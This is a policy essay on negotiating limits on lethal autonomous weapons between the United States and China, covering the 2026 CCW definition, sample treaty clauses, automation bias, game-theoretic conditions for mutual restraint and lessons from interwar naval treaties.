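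The UN text comes from a group of experts representing the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, so neither the United States nor China blocked it. Under paragraph 25, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a lethal autonomous weapon system must combine one or more weapons with other technology, "operating together", and be able to identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death, without intervention by its operator.

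Delegations disputed nearly every word. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, described a disagreement over which functions to name, and Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reported that the chair had put "identify" back into the draft. The extra verb narrows the text. If a person identifies ten vehicles as hostile and the weapon chooses which to hit, a government could argue that the weapon doesn't perform all three functions.

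The phrase "is capable of" widens the definition again. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that only what a system can do matters, not its purpose. American policy is based on intention instead. Both the directive and a bill in the U.S. Congress define a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator selected. A missile with an unused autonomous mode could therefore count as autonomous under the Geneva definition but not the American one. A state worried that a rival might suddenly switch modes would prefer the capability test. But a treaty that banned everything meeting that test would also ban a ship's automatic guns, which can hit a crewed aircraft.

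Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, sees another problem with the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded a military weather station that merely sends data to a missile battery. In a modern network, one sensor may spot the target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire. The combination changes from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance what the weapon system is.

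The text treats target groups much as American policy does. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), already said that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has only set the parameters of its targets. In September the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that people have determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that makes its own choice within a class of targets still fits the description. Directive 3000.09 draws almost the same line between one column of tanks and any tank of a given model. If the United States and China ever negotiate a definition, this distinction is probably the best place to start.

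The characterisation does not by itself prohibit anything. The report's other paragraphs call for control and human judgment, but Türkiye said for the record that it does not read them as requiring constant direct control. The chair deleted one paragraph because some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing duties, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* reports that the November talks then ended without a binding agreement.

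The characterisation also leaves out most targeting software at headquarters. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that an earlier draft would not cover AI-enabled decision-support systems. The final wording may cover more of the network, but it still excludes the whole combination if a person approves each attack.

### A one-sentence clause and five weapons

Suppose the two sides reject all these texts and start with a single sentence:

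> No weapon may attack a target unless a human operator has approved that attack.

In June 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis*, a set of realistic situations for this kind of test. Five invented cases are enough to show what is wrong with the sentence.

A ship's radar can first detect a missile flying just above the waves at about 27 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in 90 seconds, and at 900 metres a second, in 30. If eight of the faster missiles arrive together, one officer has less than four seconds to approve each defensive shot. No navy would accept a clause requiring that approval, because it would force the crew to approve shots without assessing them or be hit. By 2015, at least thirty countries had automatic defences against such short-warning attacks.

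Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, can circle over an area, detect an enemy radar by its signals and dive into it. The operator may launch it without knowing which radar it will find. If launching it counts as approving "that attack", the clause permits a weapon that chooses its own target; otherwise, the clause bans the Harpy. Each government would choose the interpretation that suited its own arsenal.

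If a pilot has chosen a tank and approved the attack, and jamming cuts the drone's video link seconds before the strike, the clause allows the drone to carry on, which is sensible. But because approval never expires under the clause, the drone could also carry on if the link had failed half an hour earlier and the tank had since driven into a village.

A commander could send two hundred drones to destroy the armoured vehicles in a valley and approve the operation once. Lawyers often use "attack" for a whole operation, and in that sense the single approval would satisfy a rule that a human must approve each attack, even though the drones would select two hundred targets that nobody had looked at.

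In one kind of targeting system, software at a headquarters proposes a person or building as a target, an officer with about 20 seconds to decide clicks to approve, and an aircraft drops the bomb. The clause clearly permits this, although the officer may have added nothing to the decision.

The clause forbids too much in the case of the ship and too little in most of the others. Better wording can mostly solve the problems with the loitering munition and the swarm. The case of the officer with 20 seconds is a different kind of problem, because the officer does exactly what the text requires.

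### Approval as a formality

In *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about software used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was male. The officers believed the software was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

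People can also defer to a machine without any pressure to produce targets. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A person decided to fire, but was neither trained nor accustomed to question the system's classification.

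*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports a similar effect in a laboratory experiment. Students did a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and all had instruments that were always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. Officers have more training than students and far more at stake, so the effect may not be the same size for them. But the students using the aid had the correct information in front of them, so giving officers more data may not help much if they have stopped looking at it.

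An agreement between rivals that requires a person to approve each attack is supposed to leave time to catch errors. If that person has too little time or evidence to judge the attack, or is not free to refuse it, the approval slows the weapon without making errors less likely, so commanders will want to shorten it. If one navy cuts its review from 60 seconds to 20, the other has a reason to cut its own to 10. Both still comply, because a person still approves each attack, so the agreement does not stop them from competing on speed.

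Governments are also setting these standards through practice. Bode et al. (2023) compared China, Russia and the United States and argued that, without global rules, states' practices will continue to shape the level and quality of human control. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, described concern in Geneva that the substance of human decisions could erode. If armed forces come to regard 20 seconds as a normal time for approving a decision, a 20-second check may be enough to satisfy a treaty that requires only "human approval".

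### A second draft

A repaired clause has to specify what the operator looks at, how much one decision covers, and when that decision expires. The numbers here are invented, and negotiators would argue about all of them.

> 1. No weapon may strike a target until an operator has viewed current sensor data on that target and decided to strike it.
> 2. One decision may cover up to ten targets if the operator has seen them together as one formation.
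> 3. A decision to strike a target that can move lapses after five minutes, and the weapon must then break off the attack.
> 4. If software at a headquarters proposed the target, the operator must check the proposal against independent evidence, must be free to reject it, and may decide on no more than six proposals an hour.
> 5. A crewed ship or a base may fire automatically at missiles, shells and uncrewed aircraft flying towards it if a person has switched this mode on and can switch it off.

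| Case | One-sentence clause | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | Forbidden in practice | Permitted |
| Loitering munition | Depends on who reads it | Forbidden unless an operator sees the particular target |
| Drone that loses its link | Permitted, however old the approval | Permitted for five minutes |
| Swarm approved as one attack | Permitted | Up to ten targets seen together for each decision |
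| Approval in 20 seconds | Permitted | Forbidden for headquarters proposals |

The exemption lets the ship defend itself, but it creates new problems. An unarmed surveillance drone that flies towards a destroyer is also an uncrewed aircraft, so the crew could legally let software shoot it down in peacetime. Negotiators could allow automatic fire at slow aircraft only within five kilometres. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes 90 seconds to cover that distance, and anyone watching it approach would already have had several minutes to respond. The software could still mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot did. The exemption also doesn't cover uncrewed boats full of explosives, which Ukraine has used to sink Russian warships. If negotiators added boats, they would have to avoid letting two patrols fire on each other automatically.

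The second draft clearly covers the loitering munition, but accepting it would mean giving up a useful capability. Radar crews switch off their radars and move when they expect an attack, and a weapon that waits overhead is useful because no operator has to find the radars first. China bought Harpies from Israel in the 1990s, so the draft would affect weapons that one of the two parties has owned for decades. Sea mines cause a similar difficulty. They attack ships that no operator has looked at, and neither navy is likely to give them up for a rule about drones. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, and this clause would probably have to do the same.

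Five minutes is more than a small drone needs to fly five kilometres, which takes three minutes at 100 kilometres an hour. An anti-ship missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers only 75 kilometres in five minutes, and American planners want to fire from much further away. A longer limit would allow that, but the target ship could move in the meantime, perhaps among other ships, and the missile would have to search for it. No single limit will suit both trench warfare and the Pacific, so the limit probably has to vary with the weapon's range.

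The commander with two hundred drones must now make at least twenty decisions, and has to find the vehicles before sending the drones to destroy them. This removes much of the swarm's advantage in speed. Armed forces might resist this provision more than any other, but it also does the most to prevent two swarms from starting a fight on their own.

A large army's headquarters can work within a limit of six approvals an hour per officer when the targets are buildings or other things that aren't about to move. At 20 seconds each, one officer can approve a hundred proposals in 33 minutes. At six an hour, the same hundred take almost 17 hours of work, which two or three officers can do in a working day. If the target is someone travelling in a car, the delay could mean losing them, and officers would be tempted to reclassify such cases as urgent battlefield decisions, which the limit doesn't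 cover.

Giving an officer ten minutes to review each proposal still doesn't guarantee that the officer uses the time to think. If the software is wrong one time in ten, an officer who approves a hundred proposals in a row has almost certainly approved at least one mistake, since the chance that all hundred were right is about 1 in 38,000. A record of refusals would be better evidence of real control than a rule about minutes, but each side would keep that record in its own headquarters.

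## When is mutual restraint stable?

Each state will keep to an agreed limit on autonomy, however well worded, only while keeping it looks better than breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a simple way to work out when that is the case.

### Four outcomes

Suppose two states each choose either to restrain, which means requiring a human decision before every attack, or to automate. Each of the four possible outcomes has a letter that stands for how much a state values it.

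| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R | S |
| **State automates** | T | P |

By convention, T stands for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for sucker, the side that holds back alone. P is normally higher than S, so a state that expects its rival to automate will automate too.

If a state expects its rival to show restraint, its best choice depends on whether T or R is higher. If T is higher, the state does better by automating whatever its rival does. Both sides then automate and get P, although both would have preferred R, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If R is higher, each side would rather show restraint as long as the other does, and the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but may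 each leave to chase a hare. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) uses both games to analyse the security dilemma.

A government ranks T above R if it thinks that faster weapons would win a fight and that its lead would last long enough to be useful. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes one in which a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them rapidly. The minister expects "a decisive edge in the air" from accelerating while the rival holds back. The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma only because the minister believes this.

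The payoff from mutual restraint (R) can exceed the payoff from defecting while the rival holds back (T) for several reasons. A government may fear that its own software will start a war by mistake, or expect its rival to copy any advance within months. It may also see little use for a military lead over a country with nuclear weapons. Jervis similarly argued that, for arms in general, the temptation to defect is weak when a state cannot turn extra weapons into a political gain.

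The same government can face different payoffs for different weapons. Letting software decide to launch nuclear missiles carries enormous risk and offers little advantage over a rival that leaves the decision to people, so the payoff from mutual restraint (R) is probably higher than the payoff from defecting alone (T). A drone that can hunt missile launchers beyond radio range is much more tempting. An agreement on nuclear launch should therefore be easier to keep than one on such drones.

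Officials may also leave R, the payoff from mutual restraint, out of their calculations. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if Britain built, if Russia built and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build, but it left out the case in which neither did. People who describe military AI as a race make the same omission when they compare only being ahead with being behind.

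### When cheating pays

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is not credible. But rival states deal with each other for years, and one that cheats today may lose the other's restraint later.

In a model that divides time into periods, such as months, d is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. If d is 0.9, a benefit next month counts for 90 percent of the same benefit now. The weight is lower if leaders are impatient or think the relationship may soon end, for example in a war.

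Suppose a state automates in secret. Its rival finds out after k periods and responds by automating permanently. The cheat gets T for k periods and P in every period after that. Adding up all the periods with their weights gives:

> Value of keeping the agreement: R/(1 − d)
>
> Value of cheating: [T(1 − dᵏ) + P dᵏ]/(1 − d)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + P dᵏ. Rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

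> dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a state gains in each period of undetected cheating, and the denominator is what it loses per period once its rival responds. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.50. In the last column of the table, d is only the chance that the relationship continues for another month, so the relationship lasts 1/(1 − d) months on average.

| Months before discovery (k) | Lowest d at which restraint pays | Average life the relationship must have |
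|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 months |
| 4 | 0.84 | 6 months |
| 12 | 0.94 | 18 months |

These requirements are mild. Even if cheating goes unnoticed for a year, the two sides need only expect about a year and a half of further dealings. But the result depends heavily on the temptation to cheat. If T is 21 instead of 5, the fraction rises to 0.90, and with a one-year lag the two sides must expect about nine and a half years of further dealings. A government that thinks autonomy could decide a war will need either very fast detection or great confidence in a long peace.

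*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) derives the same condition for continuous time and shows what it implies for lopsided deals. Suppose an agreement is worth 4 per period to one side and 2 to the other, instead of 3 to each. The fraction for the side with 2 is now 3/4, and with a four-month lag the lowest d at which it will comply rises from 0.84 to 0.93. The other side's falls to 0.71, but that doesn't help, because the agreement breaks as soon as either side prefers to cheat. A limit that mostly restricts one side's preferred weapon is therefore fragile even if that side signs it.

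The fraction (T − R)/(T − P) is also the minimum chance of discovery needed to deter a one-off decision to cheat. A state that cheats gets P if its rival discovers the cheating in time and T otherwise, so if the chance of discovery is at least that fraction, cheating does no better on average than restraint. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applied this logic to a pause in frontier AI development, not to weapons. With Gan's illustrative payoffs of 3.2 for breaking out alone, 2.5 for joint restraint and 1.0 for a race, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough. At that level, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so a government that could not survive being cheated would want a much higher chance of discovery.

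Retaliation also has to be worth carrying out. Gan's agreement works only if the state that discovers cheating would rather race than keep waiting, so P must be above S. Warnings about machine-speed war make P look worse, which strengthens restraint at first because cheats have more to lose. But if leaders come to regard two automated forces facing each other as worse than being the slower side, P drops below S and the game becomes what Jervis and others call Chicken. Each side then has a reason to automate first and dare the other to follow.

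### When neither side trusts the other

In an assurance game, both sides already want to restrain, so the threat of retaliation matters less than confidence. Let q be the probability that a state gives to its rival restraining. Its expected value is qR + (1 − q)S if it restrains and qT + (1 − q)P if it automates. Restraint is at least as good when q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S), which gives:

> q ≥ (P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)]

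With R = 5, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, the required confidence is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. A state that sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will show restraint will therefore automate, even though it prefers joint restraint to any other outcome and thinks its rival will probably show restraint.

The rival is making the same calculation. If it also needs to be two-thirds sure, a state must consider both whether the rival wants restraint and whether the rival trusts the state enough to act on that wish. Jervis noted that voicing suspicion can make the problem worse, because it gives the other side more reason to expect defection. Official claims that a competitor has little regard for human oversight may therefore make that competitor more likely to disregard it.

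States can lower the required confidence by reducing the harm they would suffer if cheated. If S rises from 0 to 1 in the example, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. Jervis thought fear of exploitation drove the security dilemma more than anything else, and that a state able to survive being cheated could wait to see what its rival did. For example, a navy whose ships can automatically defend themselves against incoming missiles has less to fear from a rival's hidden swarm. This is a strong argument for exempting such defences from a limit.

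Inspection helps in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma it shortens k, so a cheater benefits for less time, and in the assurance game it raises q. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that many arms races are assurance games, points out that verification makes defection visible without changing the payoffs. But inspection can also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war.

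### False alarms

The threat of permanent retaliation deters cheating but can end an agreement by mistake. If monitoring produces a false alarm in 2 percent of months, and a single alarm ends the agreement, two states that comply perfectly have only a 30 percent chance of keeping it for five years.

They could instead retaliate only after alarms in two successive months. If each month's error is independent, the chance that false alarms end the agreement within five years drops to about 2 percent. But a state that really cheats gains an extra month before retaliation. That month raises the lowest d from 0.50 to 0.71 when detection takes one month, but only from 0.944 to 0.948 when it takes a year, so states with slow detection lose little by waiting for a second alarm.

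However, errors may not be independent. If a drone's normal behaviour looks like autonomous targeting, it will look that way every month. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson listed imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control among the uncertainties that complicate cooperation between rivals. All three are severe for autonomy. A foreign observer who sees a drone hit a ship can't easily tell whether a pilot chose the target, and a missile may lock on to the wrong ship without anyone ordering a violation. Accidents can also end restraint permanently. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre trace the collapse of British and German limits on bombing cities to German aircraft that hit London by mistake in 1940.

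The best-known alternative to permanent retaliation is tit for tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous through computer tournaments around 1980. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won Axelrod's tournaments, but it works badly when players misread each other. If state A wrongly thinks that B has automated and retaliates for a month, B retaliates the next month, A retaliates in turn, and the two can go on punishing each other because of A's mistake.

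Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu later compared ways to handle errors in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A generous player leaves some apparent defections unpunished. A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistake without retaliating. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to errors, and contrition did even better against those that had. A contrite state would have to admit that its weapon malfunctioned, which armed forces dislike doing, and its rival would have to believe the admission.

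People also become more patient when they know that errors happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. In the main version, the computer reversed one move in eight, and players could see their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection in 63 to 77 percent of cases, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. In those games with errors, the successful strategies did not retaliate against a first defection, and many resumed cooperating after punishing.

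These players earned about $22 on average and lost only cents in a bad round, whereas a defence ministry that ignores a first violation may lose ships. The players also saw every move immediately, but a state might not learn of a violation until months later. The experiment provides good evidence that a single suspicious incident should not end an agreement, but little evidence of how many incidents a state can safely ignore.

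One advantage of limiting autonomy rather than missiles is that a state can respond to a suspected violation with a smaller and more reversible step. It can switch on an automated mode for a month and then switch it off, instead of building a hundred missiles. However, the rival may see the mode go on and have no way of knowing that it has gone off again.

### Attack, defence and the same drone

A state may know exactly what its rival has built and still not know what the rival intends to do with it. Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

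| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| **Forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

If attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive forces look alike, even a peaceful state has to buy the weapons an aggressor would want. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. If the forces look different, a peaceful state can buy defences that threaten nobody, and a rival that starts buying offensive weapons reveals its aggressive intent.

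Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out of a country's territory but cannot enter the enemy's, with fortifications as the clearest example. Short-range weapons are harder to classify because even those that seem defensive, such as anti-aircraft missiles, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

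Autonomous weapons fit into more than one box of the table. Short-range drones that sink landing craft near a beach help the defender. When two swarms are within range of each other at sea, whichever fires first has the advantage. The software may be identical in both cases, so even a rival that sees the code cannot infer the intention from it.

Range and location are probably a better basis for an agreement than whether target-selection software is offensive. A limit could allow autonomous defences close to a state's own coast while requiring a human decision for drones that can search deep inside the other's territory. Neither side would have to give up protection, and a fleet of long-range autonomous drones would itself be a warning.

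The approach works best when both sides accept the existing borders. China claims Taiwan, so Washington sees drones that could stop an invasion of the island as defensive, while Beijing sees them as an obstacle to a national goal. Making defence easier would still make war less likely, but China would not regard the result as neutral.

### Leaders, followers and shifts in power

The simple model treats the two states as equals, but one of them may be ahead. Restraint is safer for the leading state, since a violation by its rival is less likely to ruin it. Jervis cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union moved ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The leading state also has more to lose from a limit that removes its advantage,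 so it may be less willing to accept one, even though it can do so more safely.

The stability of mutual restraint depends heavily on whether the agreement freezes each side's capabilities or sets a common ceiling. Under a freeze, the side that is behind has to accept the other's lead. If the ceiling is low enough to require a human decision for every attack, the leader gives up its advantage in autonomy. If one side is better at software and the other can build more drones, each will favour a limit on whatever the other does best.

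Fearon showed that a long future makes this bargaining harder. Terms worth an extra point per month are worth about 17 points in total if the monthly discount factor d is 0.94, but 100 if d is 0.99. States that expect an agreement to last therefore have more reason to hold out for better terms, even though a long future also makes the agreement easier to enforce once they sign. Fearon also argued that states will not bargain seriously over a deal that they think nobody can enforce. Slow talks may therefore be a better sign than quick promises that both sides take the agreement seriously.

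A lead can also become less secure while both sides comply. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and the copying slows as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after two years a follower that secretly resumes work would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Those figures come from assumptions about frontier AI and do not transfer to drones, but the mechanism could. If civilian software for recognising objects and planning routes keeps improving, a state that has kept its weapons under human control for five years may be able to automate them much faster than it could have on the day it signed.

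Large shifts in power can cause wars, as Powell found in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose two states are dividing something valuable, and a war would give all of it to the winner but destroy a fraction c of it. One state's chance of winning will soon rise by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the other state prefers to fight now when Δ(1 − c) is greater than c. The shift has to exceed 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the value, and no shift is large enough if war destroys half.

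A rising state would gladly promise not to use its future strength, and a declining state would gladly accept. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. A nuclear war would be so destructive that a lead in drones is unlikely to make either the United States or China start one deliberately. Doubt that a rival will keep its promise could still wreck an agreement on autonomy, because a state that expects its rival to pull ahead and then drop the limit has a reason to drop it first.

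Powell also showed that an advantage from striking first has the same effect as a shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives the other side the chance to strike. Suppose whichever state attacks first has a 60 percent chance of winning. Peace then breaks down if war would destroy less than a sixth of what is at stake. Swarms that could disable an opposing fleet in minutes would increase the advantage of striking first, and leaders who expected a short conventional war might also expect it to destroy little. Requiring a person to approve attacks would reduce that advantage. A limit on autonomy could therefore help create the conditions in which states keep to it, provided that both sides trust it before a crisis begins.

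### The first day of a war

A state that cheats in peacetime risks losing years of its rival's restraint. During a war, it may not expect that restraint to continue anyway, and it is more tempted to automate because it could gain victory rather than just a better position.

Some restraint can be possible in a war if leaders expect the war to last. Powell cites data on 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, which lasted about 15 months on average. The next table applies the condition for restraint to a war that leaders expect to last 15 months and to one they expect to last three days. It assumes that the chance of the war ending is the same in each period and that nothing after the war counts. R and P stay at 3 and 1.

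| Expected length of the war | d | Longest tolerable lag if T = 5 | Longest tolerable lag if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 0.93 per month | 10 months | 4 months |
| 3 days | 0.67 per day | 1 day | Less than a day |

Leaders who foresee a long war can still deter violations by threatening to respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite supporting evidence from James Morrow's study of 48 interstate wars from 1900 to 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war, and that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. But *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that states have often wanted mutual restraint and failed to keep it once fighting began, for example with submarines, aerial bombing and poison gas.

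Limits on autonomy are especially vulnerable because leaders may expect the opening battle to be decisive, and because the limits are easy to remove. A state that a treaty has kept from building missiles will still lack them on the first day of a war, but a software update could overnight remove a requirement that a drone wait for approval. Any workable limit on autonomy will also need exceptions, such as for missile defence, and Lamberth and Scharre found that rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances have generally survived war less well than complete bans.

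The expectation that a limit will fail in wartime can also weaken it beforehand. Each side will want an autonomous mode ready in case the other has one, and may test it in secret. If the other side discovers the tests, it will take them for preparations for a surprise attack, whatever their purpose.

Peacetime restraint would still be valuable, most obviously because it could keep a sensor error from starting a war. The limit would be needed while both governments still want peace and have a long future to protect, so it would not have to survive the war it is meant to prevent. The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear forces were similar. Lamberth and Scharre note that the treaties limited what each side could build in peacetime, not what it could use in a war.

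How much restraint would carry over into a war depends on what the states had limited. A ban on use alone may delay automation by only hours, but a ban on testing and training with autonomous modes would leave both sides with software that no commander has reason to trust. They could still develop trustworthy software during the war. In Ukraine, self-guiding drones appeared within about two years of heavy losses to jamming, and a state that already had prototypes would need much less time. Even a delay of a few weeks would help if it covered the opening battles, when leaders know least and may still be able to stop the fighting.

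Once both sides have automated their weapons, the agreement would do little to protect soldiers and civilians from them. That protection requires rules that armies will follow in combat, and such rules are harder to sustain than a limit meant to prevent an accidental first shot.

Restraint can weaken during a crisis, before anyone fires. If leaders see a 10 percent chance each week that war will begin, d is 0.90, and with the original payoffs each side must be able to discover cheating within six weeks. At a 40 percent chance, it must do so within one week. The actual deadlines would be shorter, because these figures leave out the benefit of entering the war already automated. Monitoring that was fast enough when the two sides signed could therefore be too slow in a crisis.

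## Which past limits between rivals held, and which failed?

Rival states have tried to limit weapons for well over a century, and their record is a better guide than game theory to which limits last. Game theory can show when restraint would benefit rivals, but its results depend on payoffs that the modeler has to assume.

Lamberth and Scharre attribute that record to the desirability and feasibility of each limit. A limit is desirable if the weapon's military value is low compared with its horror or the danger it poses to stability. It is feasible if the line between permitted and forbidden is clear, armed forces can comply, states can check each other's compliance, and few states need to agree.

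Whether a limit holds usually depends most on the weapon's military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but most states have given up gas while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them. Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter little. Armies used gas in the First World War despite a binding treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement.

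Lamberth and Scharre derived these criteria from the same history the criteria are meant to explain, and it is easy to decide in hindsight that a weapon was never very useful. The framework therefore works better as a checklist than as a predictor of success.

### Evidence from 48 wars

In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, James Morrow (2009) studied 48 wars to measure how strong reciprocity was and where it worked best. He rated how well each side followed the laws of war on eight subjects, using four levels from full compliance to none.

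If one side went from full compliance to none, the other's compliance typically fell by about one level. Enemies' compliance ratings differed more often than they matched, so reciprocity was much looser than tit for tat. States rarely kept the rules while their enemy often broke them, and many that did had little ability to retaliate.

Compliance depended about as much on what the rule covered as on how the enemy behaved. It was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians. Morrow (2014) attributes this to how much control commanders have. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. In *Assessing Variation across Issues*, Morrow places bombing and war at sea between these extremes, because junior officers such as ship captains can break the rules on their own. Violations by individuals also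 make it hard to tell whether the enemy's government is trying to comply.

A limit on autonomy could fall at either end of this range. If the software that chooses targets is kept at headquarters and crews cannot install it, the limit resembles the one on gas. If every drone carries the software and crews can switch it on, or if compliance depends on how long an officer studies a screen, any tired crew can break the rule. Limits on what a system is able to do should therefore hold better than limits only on how it is used.

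Morrow's data also suggest that violations of one rule do not usually lead to violations of others. Of 28 possible links between violations on one subject and retaliation on another, five were statistically significant at the 10 percent level, and chance alone would produce about three. If this pattern holds for new weapons, violating an agreement on drones would not necessarily lead to the mistreatment of prisoners of war.

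Chilton, in *Gaming the Laws of War*, found Morrow's methods hard to follow and questioned how well results drawn mostly from the world wars apply to the future. One of the examples that Chilton thinks illustrates the theory best is also doubtful. About 4 percent of Western prisoners died in German camps in the Second World War, compared with 57 percent of Soviet prisoners. The Soviet Union had not ratified the relevant treaty, but Nazi racial policy probably explains much more of the difference.

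### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy to stop the competition. The treaty limited capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers at the core of a fleet. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, it allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

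Battleships had high military value, so the signatories made a real sacrifice when they scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half-built. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. The limit was also feasible, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreigners could watch, and only five states had to agree. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer version of Lamberth and Scharre's study, notes that the treaty had no verification provisions, perhaps because the signatories expected to see construction for themselves.

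The negotiators anticipated some evasions. They limited the guns on aircraft carriers so that nobody could put a flight deck on a battleship and call it a carrier, according to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018). But they left a much bigger gap by limiting cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns without limiting their number, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. The navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum size. A conference in Geneva failed to settle the matter in 1927. The London treaty of 1930 finally capped heavy cruisers at 15 for Britain, 18 for the United States and 12 for Japan, according to Naval Gazing (2019).

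Japan then prepared to get around the London limits. It built four Mogami-class ships with 6.1-inch guns, so that they counted as light cruisers, but designed them to take eight-inch guns later. After the treaties lapsed, it fitted the larger guns, which made all four heavy cruisers. This is an early example of designing for breakout, in which a state complies with a limit while doing most of the work needed to exceed it later.

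Japan's government increasingly resented its smaller share. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits ended two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

The limit on capital ships lasted about 14 years. It failed because one party no longer wanted it, although the ships were as easy to count in 1936 as in 1922. The gap in the treaty's limits on cruisers is more instructive for autonomy, because it shows how quickly competition moves to whatever a treaty does not limit. Changing the guns on a Mogami-class cruiser took months in a shipyard, whereas an equivalent change to a drone may take only a software update.

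### Submarines and bombers

The London treaty also restated an old rule that submarines, like surface warships, had to make sure a merchant ship's crew and passengers were safe before sinking it. Germany accepted this rule in 1936. The rule was clear, and survivors could report violations, but a submarine that obeyed it risked being destroyed.

A submarine survives by staying hidden. If it surfaced to give a warning, a merchant ship with one gun could sink it or radio its position to warships. It also had no room for another ship's crew. Germany had tried to follow similar rules early in the First World War, but Britain had responded by arming merchant ships, some of them disguised as easy targets, which made it more dangerous for submarines to comply.

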